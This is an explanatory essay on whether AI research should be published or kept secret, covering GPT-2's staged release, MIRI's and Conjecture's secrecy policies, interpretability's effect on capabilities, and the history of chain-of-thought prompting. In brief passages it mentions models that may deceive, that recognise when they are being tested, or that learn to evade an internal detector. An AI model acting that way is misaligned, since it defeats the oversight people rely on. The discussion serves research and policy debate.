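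### What the delay bought

Nobody outside OpenAI published a comparable model for about six months. On the simplest calculation, releasing the weights in February would have given outsiders such a model about six months earlier. The true figure may be larger, because the delay itself probably encouraged people to make copies. Clark suspects that people would have made fewer copies if OpenAI had released the model, since they would have felt less need to prove the company wrong. The full title of the Brown students' post, *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, gives his view some support.

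After August the delay protected very little. OpenAI acknowledged in November that other groups had released larger models since then, but it had kept to its schedule to provide a complete example of a staged release. In August, Clark had told MIT Technology Review that the field would need a stock of such examples before it built anything really dangerous, and that OpenAI was creating one. The Grover team and the AI company Hugging Face did imitate OpenAI by holding back large models at first.

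The delay probably prevented little harm, because the danger did not yet exist. Clark writes that every misuse OpenAI listed eventually happened, but mostly with far better systems released much later, and with less effect than he had expected. OpenAI had imagined what a group as skilled as itself might do with the model, but misuse grew when simple interfaces such as ChatGPT let people with no technical skill use language models.

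A longer delay could not have kept the model scarce either. gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026) puts the original training cost at $43,000 and quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in January 2026 trained a model of the same standard in three hours for about $73. The cost had fallen nearly six hundredfold in seven years.

OpenAI designed its precautions against misuse. It withheld the full model, but the findings it published mattered more to anyone chiefly worried about capability jumps. The paper showed abilities rising as the model got bigger, and the announcement predicted further gains from more data and compute. Clark recalls that OpenAI's staff looked at GPT-2 and saw all the successors they could build by scaling it up. Rivals could see the same trend, and any with enough money could act on it. By August, the chip company NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2 model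 with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was still withholding.

### Why software security is a poor guide

OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Under this practice, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker first and waits to tell the public until the maker has had time to write a patch. OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security, and Gokaslan pointed out that such delays often last only about a month. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay because he thought these models were not dangerous. When his own team published such a model, he argued that the dangers were a reason for openness, since defenders needed the tools as well.

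Shevlane and Dafoe thought the debate had borrowed too readily from software security. Their framework compares how much a publication helps attackers cause harm with how much it helps defenders prevent it. Attackers gain most if they are in the Goldilocks zone, where they can use the knowledge but couldn't get it any other way.

The same two considerations apply to defenders, who gain little from a paper if they already knew its contents. But defenders also need a solution, so publication helps them more if it prompts many people to look for one, if a good one exists, and if that solution can spread easily to everyone at risk. The table applies these tests to a typical software flaw and to machine-written text.

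| Question | Typical software flaw | Machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find | Some governments might, but many weaker groups would not |
| Can attackers use it? | Easily, if someone supplies the code | Easily with a finished model, much less so with only a paper |
| Would defenders get it anyway? | Often not, because each flaw is one of many hidden ones | Quite possibly, because large platforms employ AI researchers |
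| Is there a fix? | Usually a patch, within weeks | Only partial ones, such as detectors |
| Can the fix spread? | Yes, through automatic updates | Slowly, because people must change how they judge what they read |

The answers to the last two questions are favorable for software, which is why disclosing software flaws usually improves security. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast these flaws with a weakness in locks that a researcher published in 2003, which let anyone with one key to a building work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths were furious. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge is the extreme case, since it helps people make a bomb but not build a shelter.

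They expect misuse of AI to resemble the locks more than the software, because people can use AI to imitate others and exploit ordinary habits of trust. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. Recognising colleagues by their voices is a useful habit that nobody can patch. Detectors help, but attackers can use them too. Grover's developers ran its fake articles through their own detector and kept the ones that passed. These were harder to catch, at least until the developers retrained the detector on them.

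Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which might still outweigh that harm. The Brown students also had a reasonable point about defence, since large language models were then the best tools for recognising machine-written text. OpenAI gave better detection as a reason for the final release.

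For a method that might cause a capability jump, the hardest questions in the framework are again whether a fix exists and how it would spread. Safety researchers would have to make the method safe and persuade every developer to adopt their version before a careless developer used the original. Developers could not automatically update weights that people had already downloaded.

### Reviewing research before publication

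People had already proposed checking AI research for dangers before publishing it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. The Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles from the same year, endorsed both restricting access when misuse was likely to endanger the public and keeping AI research open to all. By 2019 Google was reviewing its research for potential abuse before sharing it.

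Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted the field to settle who should make such decisions and who should pay for them. They noted that a laboratory has many options between full publication and silence, because it can vary what it releases, when, and to whom. They also suggested assessing risks before the research begins, as ethics boards do for experiments on people, but conceded that this is difficult when the research aims at very general abilities. A related paper, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), called for regular workshops at the main conferences and for institutions to take on work that individual researchers would find burdensome.

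Machine-learning researchers were fairly receptive to pre-publication review. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, shortly before the final GPT-2 release, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. Of these, 59% agreed that institutions should practise such review, though only 20% agreed strongly. The question described review as serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, so agreeing did not commit anyone to withholding a paper.

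Among those asked, 84% said that researchers must always publish a general description of their methods, while only 22% said the same of the trained model. Each person answered for three of seven aspects of research, so each figure comes from well under half of the sample. The figures nonetheless match what OpenAI had done. They also pose a problem for anyone who wants to keep dangerous ideas quiet, because researchers were least willing to withhold the general method.

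Some formal review followed. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, began requiring authors to describe the possible impact of their work, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds. OpenAI's own practice changed more. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) recounts that a year after GPT-2, the company sold online access to its successor, GPT-3, instead of releasing the model. A company that runs its own model can cut off customers who misuse it, which it cannot do once the weights are public. It can also charge for access, so outsiders could no longer easily tell whether a company kept a model private out of caution or for profit. OpenAI published a paper on how it built GPT-3, but within a few years it was keeping important methods secret as well.

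## Safety research kept private at MIRI and Conjecture

In November 2018, three months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, MIRI announced that it would stop publishing most of its research. MIRI was a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that aimed to make future AI systems safe and sold no AI products. Under its new policy of nondisclosure by default, it would usually make an exception only when it expected a release to bring a specific benefit to safety (MIRI, 2018). Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, signed the statement, which he wrote with colleagues. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios reporters called the policy the most extreme reaction they had yet seen to the risks of openness.

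### Why safety research might make AI more capable

Soares described MIRI's work as "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, infinity confused even the best mathematicians of 1700 but need not confuse a good student today. MIRI believed researchers were just as confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal. It was also looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors.

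A clearer theory of how to aim AI systems might or might not help people build more powerful ones. Soares illustrated both possibilities with analogies from mathematics.

In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. Given a number between 3.9 and 4.1, it calculates that the square root is between about 1.97 and 2.03. This guarantees the error is no larger than the user assumed, but it doesn't make the computer faster. If alignment research is like this, MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible so that AI developers adopt them.

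Probability theory was central to how people discovered modern machine learning, even though it can't recognise a cat in a photograph and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability. If alignment research is similar, publishing it could eventually help someone build a more capable system that is no safer.

Soares thought it was very hard to predict which ideas an insight might lead to five or ten years later, so he favoured long delays before release. The same worry later made people at MIRI reluctant to explain how capable AI agents might be built. He conceded that the danger was smaller if existing methods were already close to producing smarter-than-human AI, because a new theory would then have little time to influence capability research. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if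 that time was very short.

The analogies show that safety research could advance capabilities, but not how often it does. Probability theory is also an awkward example for advocates of secrecy because its other uses have been enormously valuable. MIRI itself seems to have had a false alarm over logical induction, its theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure the theory was safe to release. Soares acknowledged that machine-learning researchers had no practical use for it.

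### The reasons and the costs

Soares gave five reasons for the policy, and danger was only part of the case:

1. MIRI was in a hurry, because it thought AI could cause a catastrophe and did not know how soon.
2. Its half-formed ideas would not help many other people. Soares compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.
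3. Researchers would make faster progress if they spent less time explaining and justifying their intuitions to a wide audience.
4. They would think more freely if they did not have to worry that an idea might help capability research.
5. Even if such a worry turned out to be silly, they could deal with it before publishing an idea instead of before mentioning it to a colleague.

The fourth reason came from experience at MIRI's closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a lengthy process. Researchers reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there. Soares reasoned that people who try to have only ideas that are safe to share with everybody will also avoid the many that are only probably safe.

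This evidence is weak because it consists of researchers' impressions of their own thinking. A retreat also removes distractions, which may have helped more than secrecy did. In 2020, some of MIRI's researchers moved to the countryside to live and work together during the pandemic. They again felt that their research was moving faster, although they were already used to secrecy.

Soares also wanted MIRI to be able to decide later which findings to develop and whether to share them with the public or only with other closed groups. He admitted that waiting would give others less time to build on the work and make it more likely that someone would duplicate it.

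He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get feedback from outsiders and persuade donors that its work deserved support. It would also do less to speed up other people's research, and would face the social and practical burdens of keeping secrets. He planned to offset some of the hiring problems and wasn't very worried about the effect on other people's research, but he expected MIRI to face the remaining problems in full. Even so, he predicted that the policy would significantly speed up MIRI's research overall.

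### A programme that "largely failed"

Two years later, MIRI (2020) reported that the research its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed". Soares explained that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved to different work. MIRI had continued to publish some research, including new mathematical models of agents and their environments, but it warned that the published research did not represent its work overall.

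Soares was unsure whether MIRI's private research had failed because of its execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory. Secrecy could have made any of these worse, since an outsider might have spotted a flaw in the first year. But outsiders might also have paid no attention, and Soares had found that most people misunderstood even MIRI's published work. The effect of secrecy is hard to judge because ambitious research often fails and no other group ran the same programme in public. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most alignment proposals that other groups had published.

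The result counts somewhat against Soares's prediction of faster research, because he said in 2020 that the work had moved too slowly. But without a comparison, nobody can tell whether it would have gone faster in the open. Outsiders also can't tell whether secrecy prevented any harm. If the unpublished work contained a dangerous insight, keeping it private may have been worth the drawbacks. If it didn't, MIRI accepted those drawbacks for nothing, and other researchers may now repeat its mistakes because they can't read about them.

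In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication higher priorities than research, and it now seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It did not attribute the change to problems with secrecy.

MIRI still raised about $6.4 million in 2020, mostly from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and decided not to hold a winter fundraiser. Raising money was harder with donors who did not already know the organisation well. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one forum commenter asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. The commenter thought that withholding research might be reasonable when asking a few large donors for money, but was a poor way to raise it from the public. The commenter suggested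 that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could at least say how many hours they had taken and whether they were still going.

A MIRI employee replied that the lists were not missing out of fear of helping capability research. MIRI published some budgets and outputs, but wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without exhaustively justifying each one. The employee called one large, speculative research push the right bet, even though it had produced essentially nothing, and admitted having no comparison to help outsiders assess future projects. All of this may be true, but donors would have to take MIRI's word for it. A MIRI-funded researcher had earlier written that it was fair to judge alignment organisations only by what they publish.

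### Conjecture's rules for keeping secrets

MIRI had announced that it would keep its research private by default. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published its internal procedure for handling information that could speed up AI capabilities, and invited other organisations to copy or improve it. Before co-founding Conjecture, Connor Leahy had decided in 2019 not to release his copy of GPT-2.

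The policy covers code, techniques and theories that make training faster. It also forbids staff to reveal that Conjecture is using, or is interested in using, a published technique for this purpose. Revealing this could draw attention to the technique, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

Secrets are harder to keep when more people know them. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%. Conjecture therefore restricts the sharing of information between projects, even inside the company, and assigns every project one of three levels of secrecy.

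| Level | Who may know | What it takes to share more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator must agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture or another safety organisation | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing, but nobody can take the information back |

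The coordinator, Leahy, has access to every secret and private project. He and each project's leader choose its level of secrecy at the start. Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy needs a good reason to refuse. Staff should start a project as secret if it could conceivably advance AI capabilities.

Suppose a researcher named Maya is working on a public project about how a small language model stores facts. She notices that changing the order of the training examples halves the computing power needed for training. She tells only the project's leader and Leahy, and the three of them set up a separate secret project. They list everyone who knows, for now just themselves, and move her notes to a restricted folder. They also agree in writing that she may tell colleagues she is studying training data, but nothing more.

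Maya then wants help from an engineer. She asks the project leader first, and everyone on the list can object. Leahy settles any disagreement and can veto the engineer even if everyone else agrees. At a conference, a stranger tells Maya about an idea very similar to hers. She may ask how far the stranger has got but can't discuss her own work, even if they may never meet again.

Larger tests later show that the method works only on tiny models, so the team wants to publish. Everyone on the project, including Leahy, must first agree to reclassify it as private. To make it public, they must all agree again, and most of the outside advisers must approve. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and several other alignment researchers as advisers. If the team has five members besides Leahy, and each of the six has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 47% chance that this harmless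 finding will be blocked at the first step.

Suppose Maya had accidentally revealed the method over dinner. She should tell her project leader and Leahy before going back to the people who heard it, so that they can decide together what to say. Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes, but anyone who leaks deliberately, including senior managers, loses their job. Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate and must be open about the decision with the others who know the secret. If he is the suspect, a colleague decides instead.

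Starting a secret project is much easier than ending one. That makes sense if leaks are far worse than delays, but it also means harmless findings will pile up in secret. The rules also depend heavily on Leahy's judgement, and they are designed to prevent accidental leaks rather than spying.

When talking to outsiders, staff should be honest if asked directly whether they are keeping secrets, but otherwise avoid hinting that there are any. Conjecture recognised that this could be isolating, particularly for employees whose friends were mostly colleagues, and that stressed or lonely people are more likely to leak. It suggested giving people some work they could talk about, or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a secret project.

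### Did interpretability research help build better models?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, step by step, what a trained model computes internally. Many safety researchers hope it will reveal whether a model is deceiving people. In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* whether such research might also help people make models more capable. They knew of two papers on improving capabilities whose authors confirmed that a discovery at Anthropic had been a core motivation.

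The discovery was the induction head, a part of a language model that continues patterns from earlier in a text. If a story mentions Marta Lindqvist and "Marta" comes up again, an induction head looks up the word that followed the earlier "Marta" and raises the probability that "Lindqvist" comes next. Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that these heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. The evidence was strong for small, simplified models, but only correlational for larger ones.

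That December, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this idea to improve state-space models, a rival to the Transformer design behind most language models. A Transformer uses attention to compare every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State-space models carry a running memory through the text, which takes much less computation for long texts, but they were worse at language. To find out why, the team tested them on two simple exercises related to induction heads. In one, the model had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker. Two existing state-space designs scored 36% and 7%, while attention scored 100%.

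The team then designed a new layer, called H3, with one part that stores recent symbols, another that stores information for longer, and multiplications that compare the two with the current input. It also scored 100%. The next table shows the perplexity of models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary text. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

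| Design | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Two older state-space designs | 24.9 and 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Better of the older designs, plus two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3, plus two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 nearly closed the gap with the Transformer, so studying induction heads seems to have helped. But the models that beat the Transformer also contained attention, and the older design did almost as well as H3 once it had two attention layers. The new layer can therefore explain little of the best result.

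Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) extended H3 into a design called Hyena, again using tests based on interpretability research. With 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer with 20% less training computation. However, a later survey, *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), notes that Hyena may still do worse than attention at retrieving a specific item from earlier in a text, which is close to the ability the tests were meant to capture.

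The tests may have mattered more than either design. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) put together small exercises that take only minutes of training, partly inspired by research on how Transformers work inside. They also trained more than 500 language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and designs that did well on the exercises tended to do well at language too. The best designs combined several kinds of layer and had up to 20% lower perplexity than existing ones for the same amount of computation. Such tests could save developers a lot of money when choosing between designs, though the leading models are much larger than the ones trained here.

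Some of the credit belongs to older research. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) attributes one of the main exercises, in which a model must recall which value went with which key, to Anthropic's paper. But *Zoology* (2023) traces nearly the same exercise back to 2014. People designing new models might well have found the weakness in state-space models without Anthropic's paper. The paper probably led them to look there sooner, though perhaps not by much.

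### The argument over publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan thought publication was good unless it advanced capabilities more than alignment. It brings in newcomers, lets groups build on each other's work and exposes mistakes. But they expected interpretability to become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for safety, so they were not very reassured by its modest effects so far. A few findings would probably account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, and five harmless publications would be little evidence that a sixth, more important one would also be harmless.

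They recommended showing risky work to a few trusted people first, and publishing low-risk work widely. Publishing another example of a known mechanism would carry very little risk, while a basic insight into how networks store information might lead to much more efficient models. This approach still requires someone to recognise a dangerous insight in advance, which Soares considered very hard.

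Some people feared that shared insights would mostly help capability research, because it has far more researchers than interpretability does. One commenter argued from the same imbalance that publication helps the smaller field more, because that field gains more from each new result. In a related discussion, another commenter said that one more way to improve a model adds little if many already exist, whereas a first workable way to align it could be invaluable. Which field benefits more also depends on how replaceable each insight is, not just on how many researchers each field has.

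Several participants doubted that the two kinds of insight could be separated. One compared the problem to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. A researcher in another forum exchange argued that measurement can separate them in practice, by recording a model's general performance alongside its performance on safety tests. This works for a particular technique, such as a new way to detect hidden malicious behaviour. It would not have shown the effect of the induction-heads paper, because the paper changed no model's score until others designed new models with it in mind.

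Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, opposed secrecy because the field was still bad at interpreting models and needed many more people. He thought that research too harmful to publish was usually not worth doing, and that beginners worried about this far too much. Stephen Casper, another researcher, noted that making a model easier to interpret often makes it less capable.

Soares took a more moderate position than MIRI's policy might suggest. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he guessed that the field was not yet close to major capability insights and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected it to stumble on such insights before it made AI safe, and thought it would have to become private before then. He wanted researchers at different organisations to share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.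 It is hard to know when to make this change, because researchers may recognise the danger only after publishing the insight that reveals it.

### What interpretability groups publish now

Most of the field kept publishing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and nonprofits, openly discusses using interpretability to improve how models train and run. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists studies from October 2025 on whether models can report on their own internal states and how they keep count. Anthropic also shared preliminary ideas in its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. These publications can't show what research Anthropic keeps private.

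Some researchers now regard better models as a goal of interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) counted H3 among the field's successes and called for more improvements of that kind, but he could not point to a comparable success in safety. A possible example is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested, which Nanda praised in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's turn towards practical safety problems.

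The start-up Goodfire has gone further by using interpretability in training itself. In February 2026 it published a method for reducing a model's false statements by rewarding it according to features of its internal activity. Goodfire says this approach can guide AI systems towards human values, instead of leaving developers to rely on expensive training with unpredictable results. Critics worry that a model trained to satisfy an internal detector may learn to evade it, so that the detector stops working when people need it. Goodfire says it is managing this risk.

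Openness has also let researchers correct each other. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

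## The argument over explaining how AI agents could be built

In 2023 someone planning an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest asked for advice on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post. The essay would explain Nate Soares's view that an AI system needs agency to carry out ambitious tasks. For example, a program told to build a profitable business has to set itself smaller goals, notice when a plan is failing and try something else, while a program that answers questions about tax law only has to produce one good answer at a time.

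In *Is it worth avoiding detailed discussions of expectations*, the writer worried that a clear argument that powerful AI has to be agentic might do harm, because it would give developers who want powerful AI a reason to work on agency. The writer had thought of examples that made the argument clearer than MIRI's own explanations did. The writer also suspected that MIRI's staff were being vague on purpose, because they often seemed to say only that anyone who thought about it would end up agreeing. If the idea was dangerous, the writer argued, MIRI should say nothing, since plenty of people in AI companies could work out the rest from a hint.

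### Reasons to speak plainly

The writer leaned towards explaining the argument in full. AI researchers pay more attention to successful experiments than to abstract ideas. If an argument did persuade somebody to run an experiment, the idea must have been fairly plausible already, so another researcher would probably have tried it within a couple of months. Most such experiments wouldn't impress anyone. Explaining the argument would also give people concerned about AI risk a better idea of what was coming, whether or not any experiment worked.

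The two months are a guess, and they apply to a single experiment. An argument that changed what a whole company wanted to build could have a larger effect. One possible example, which the writer gave in a footnote, is that talk of AI as a contest with only one winner may have encouraged developers to move as fast as they could.

The replies didn't settle the matter. One commenter pointed out that the writer's argument wasn't specific to agency and would count equally against hiding any idea about AI. The commenter was happy with that conclusion, and thought alignment researchers were suppressing ideas that capability researchers already knew. Another commenter described a trade-off, since a better theory of how advanced AI will work helps both alignment and capability researchers, and added that safety researchers may think more broadly about possible designs than developers do, so they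 shouldn't assume that developers have thought of everything. A third recommended writing down the obvious things to try and checking the papers published six months later, saying that all of them would have appeared by then.

A commenter who had read MIRI's published conversations from 2021 thought the staff had explained themselves as well as they could, but that the concepts were counterintuitive and the staff sometimes moved on when an explanation failed. Nobody offered evidence on whether MIRI was being unclear on purpose. But its policy of nondisclosure by default made the suspicion reasonable, because once readers know an organisation keeps secrets, they can't tell caution from unclear writing. Advocates of secrecy seldom mention this drawback.

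### The case for saying nothing

Some contributors to the same forum want alignment researchers to stop publishing almost anything about AI. They see alignment and capability research as a race, so they think a finding should be published only if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. They think such findings are rare, partly because capability research has far more people and money. Like Soares, they doubt that researchers can recognise a dangerous finding in advance, and nobody can take back a publication.

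Advocates of silence argue that researchers should avoid discussing even ideas that are already public, because if an idea has reached 85% of the people who could use it, further discussion could bring that to 87%. They think adding a warning label doesn't help, because readers can use it to identify powerful ideas. They admit that alignment researchers would find their work harder if they couldn't talk to each other in public, and that no good private channel exists, but they still favor silence. Some make an exception for research on what goals an AI system should have, as opposed to how to give it goals, because developers can do little with research of the first kind.

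Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to give answers people prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop it, and OpenAI used it to turn an erratic text predictor into a product that almost anyone could use. Others doubt that developers would have taken much longer to find something similar without their help.

The imbalance in numbers also supports openness. Suppose ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and all are equally good. If every safety researcher switched to capability work, capability research would speed up by about 10%. The help they give it by accident must be much smaller, perhaps 1%, which would make a system that is ten years away arrive five weeks sooner. If silence halved the pace of safety research, the harm would far outweigh the benefit of a five-week delay.

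This calculation counts every researcher's output as equal, but the case for silence rests on rare exceptions. If one idea in a thousand is worth more than all the others together, counting researchers is a poor guide to who will find it. Still, the calculation shows that advocates of silence must believe either that safety researchers are unusually likely to find an important capability idea, or that their published work does so little for safety that losing half of it hardly matters. Some advocates hold the second view, which is more a judgement about the quality of alignment research than about secrecy.

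### Waiting for somebody else to publish

A more moderate argument for silence is that safety researchers don't need the information right away. Suppose a safety researcher works out a key ingredient of advanced AI. Sharing it could help other safety researchers develop a new safeguard, but if the idea is correct, somebody else will probably publish it sooner or later, and they can start on the safeguard then. They have plenty of other useful work in the meantime. If a company discovers the ingredient and keeps it secret instead, its own safety team can develop the safeguard, with less pressure from rivals.

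Whether this works depends on how developers react to the idea. Suppose they need two years to build a dangerous system once they take the idea seriously, the safeguard takes three years, and somebody else would discover and demonstrate the idea in 18 months.

| What happens | Dangerous system arrives | Safeguard is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher publishes, and developers act at once | After 2 years | After 3 years |
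| Researcher publishes, but developers ignore it until the later demonstration | After 3½ years | After 3 years |
| Researcher waits | After 3½ years | After 4½ years |

If developers would act on the idea at once, waiting to publish is better, because the safeguard is a year late either way but waiting gives safety researchers an extra 18 months for other work. If developers would ignore the idea until somebody showed that it worked, the safeguard is finished in time only if the idea is published. So the case for waiting is strong for a method that developers could use immediately, but weak for the kind of abstract argument the LessWrong writer had in mind.

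Safety work also varies in how much of the idea it needs. Research on what a present-day model computes internally requires no view about agency. Designing permissions for an AI system that can spend money, or working out who is liable when it causes damage, requires people to expect such systems but not to know how to train them. Only a small part of the work, such as testing a safeguard against a particular design, needs the technical details early. A researcher might do that part with a few trusted colleagues, which risks a leak but allows some discussion without publication. The argument for waiting therefore supports withholding a training method more strongly than withholding the claim that agents are coming.

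Leaving the safeguard to a company's own safety team is also risky because the team may be small, its managers may be in a hurry, and nobody outside the company would know there was anything to check.

### What an untested idea is worth

Many machine-learning researchers think that people who argue for silence greatly overestimate the value of ideas. Ideas that make models much more capable are hard to find, and the literature is full of clever ones that turned out to be useless. Developers already have more suggestions than they can test, and tend to ignore any that lack strong experimental results or a famous advocate. Knowing which ideas work would be more valuable to them. On this view, a forum post proposing an untested idea reveals very little of value.

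People outside the leading companies also struggle to judge how new their ideas are, because so much of the best work is secret. A safety researcher who is too worried to test an idea may believe for years that it is dangerous, when an afternoon's experiment would have shown that it did nothing. A researcher who finds a way to make training cheaper and then tries it on a larger model will almost certainly realize that this is capability research. Several opponents of general silence would willingly keep such a result private.

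The basic design of an AI agent is hard to hide because it is so simple. A developer connects a model that only answers questions to some software tools, asks it which action would best advance a goal, carries out the action, tells it what happened, and repeats. Forum users have described this loop to explain why a model that only answers questions could still become dangerous. Nobody can make this safety argument without also revealing the basic design.

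The loop is useless if the model picks bad actions. The forum writers had been arguing about this for some time. *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) discusses the researcher Eric Drexler's distinction between agents, whose goals cover many subjects and long periods, and services that each produce a specific output. It also discusses a commenter's suggestion that intelligence and agency are separate, and that intelligence is the hard part. If so, explaining agency reveals only the easier part. That was more reassuring when models were weak. As they improve, agency may become the only part missing, which would make explaining it more hazardous.

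Vagueness does more harm to safety researchers than to developers. Developers can fill in the gaps in a partial argument by experiment, which a civil servant or a researcher at a small nonprofit usually can't do. And nobody can find the mistake in an argument that its author won't spell out. *AGI isn't just a technology* argues openly that explicit subgoals help with planning and that AI will probably end up with all the agency that humans have. Its author would be far less worried about AI if that were wrong. This may be the main disagreement between people who fear advanced AI and people who don't, and they can't make progress on it if one side keeps its reasons to itself.

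### Chain of thought, found again and again

Chain-of-thought prompting offers a rare chance to check how long a simple idea about language models stays known only to its discoverer. The technique gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose a bus has 31 passengers, 14 get off, 9 get on, and then half of those on board leave. A model that must immediately say how many remain may guess. If it first writes 31 − 14 = 17, 17 + 9 = 26, and half of 26 is 13, each step is easy and it can read the earlier results.

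People began using the technique soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and a Google paper made it famous in January 2022. *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a bibliography by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, collects many of the early examples. The first entry below comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, who recalled it in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023).

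| When | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI trained GPT-3 | OpenAI staff | Discussed the idea internally |
| 2020 | Players on the message board 4chan | Got fictional characters in a text game to work through arithmetic |
| 2020 | A user named blixt | Had GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses |
| 2020 | Robertson | Broke a calculation into steps for GPT-3 |
| 2021 | Nye and colleagues | Published a paper on "scratchpads" for intermediate work |
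| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues at Google | Published the paper that popularised the name |

Christiano wrote that the idea appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release. One person's silence delays an idea like this by almost no time. If any one of the 2020 discoverers had kept quiet, the others would still have found it that summer.

EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Connor Leahy co-founded, found chain-of-thought prompting, decided that it was a dangerous advance and kept it secret for a while before publishing. Leahy believed that the group was the first in the world to find it, which is doubtful given how quickly gamers did. If he was wrong, the mistake is understandable, because anyone else who was keeping it secret wouldn't have announced it.

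Yet the idea took about a year and a half to become widely known. Christiano says this was because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well. Robertson's experience supports this. In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (2020), Robertson used the game AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, with one copy of the model picking out the next number and another keeping the running total. The method needed a couple of retries and struggled with large sums, and Robertson nearly gave up several times. A reader who tried the opening prompt got a confused answer. The post was public the whole time, but it would not have persuaded a busy engineer to change anything.

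Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, draws a different lesson from the delay. The famous chain-of-thought paper came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, so a model the public was already using turned out to be much more capable than most people had thought. Testing before release may therefore not establish what a model can do. This was a small jump in the capability of a finished model, and it was only partly hidden, because anonymous gamers had noticed it and OpenAI's staff had discussed it before the paper appeared.

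One example is limited evidence, and this one favours openness in several ways. Trying the idea cost almost nothing, so thousands of people could discover it by accident while playing a game. Far fewer people could discover an idea that requires a new training run on thousands of chips. The example also reflects a selection effect, because people can only count the discoverers of an idea that became public. If a company has kept a method secret for three years and nobody else has found it, the method is left out of the count.

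Published alignment theory probably did lead one person to a capability technique. Robertson called the idea unoriginal, and the post's terms "amplifying" a model and "factoring" a question come from earlier work by Christiano and others on how to make AI safe. That influence didn't matter much, because people with no interest in alignment found the technique too.

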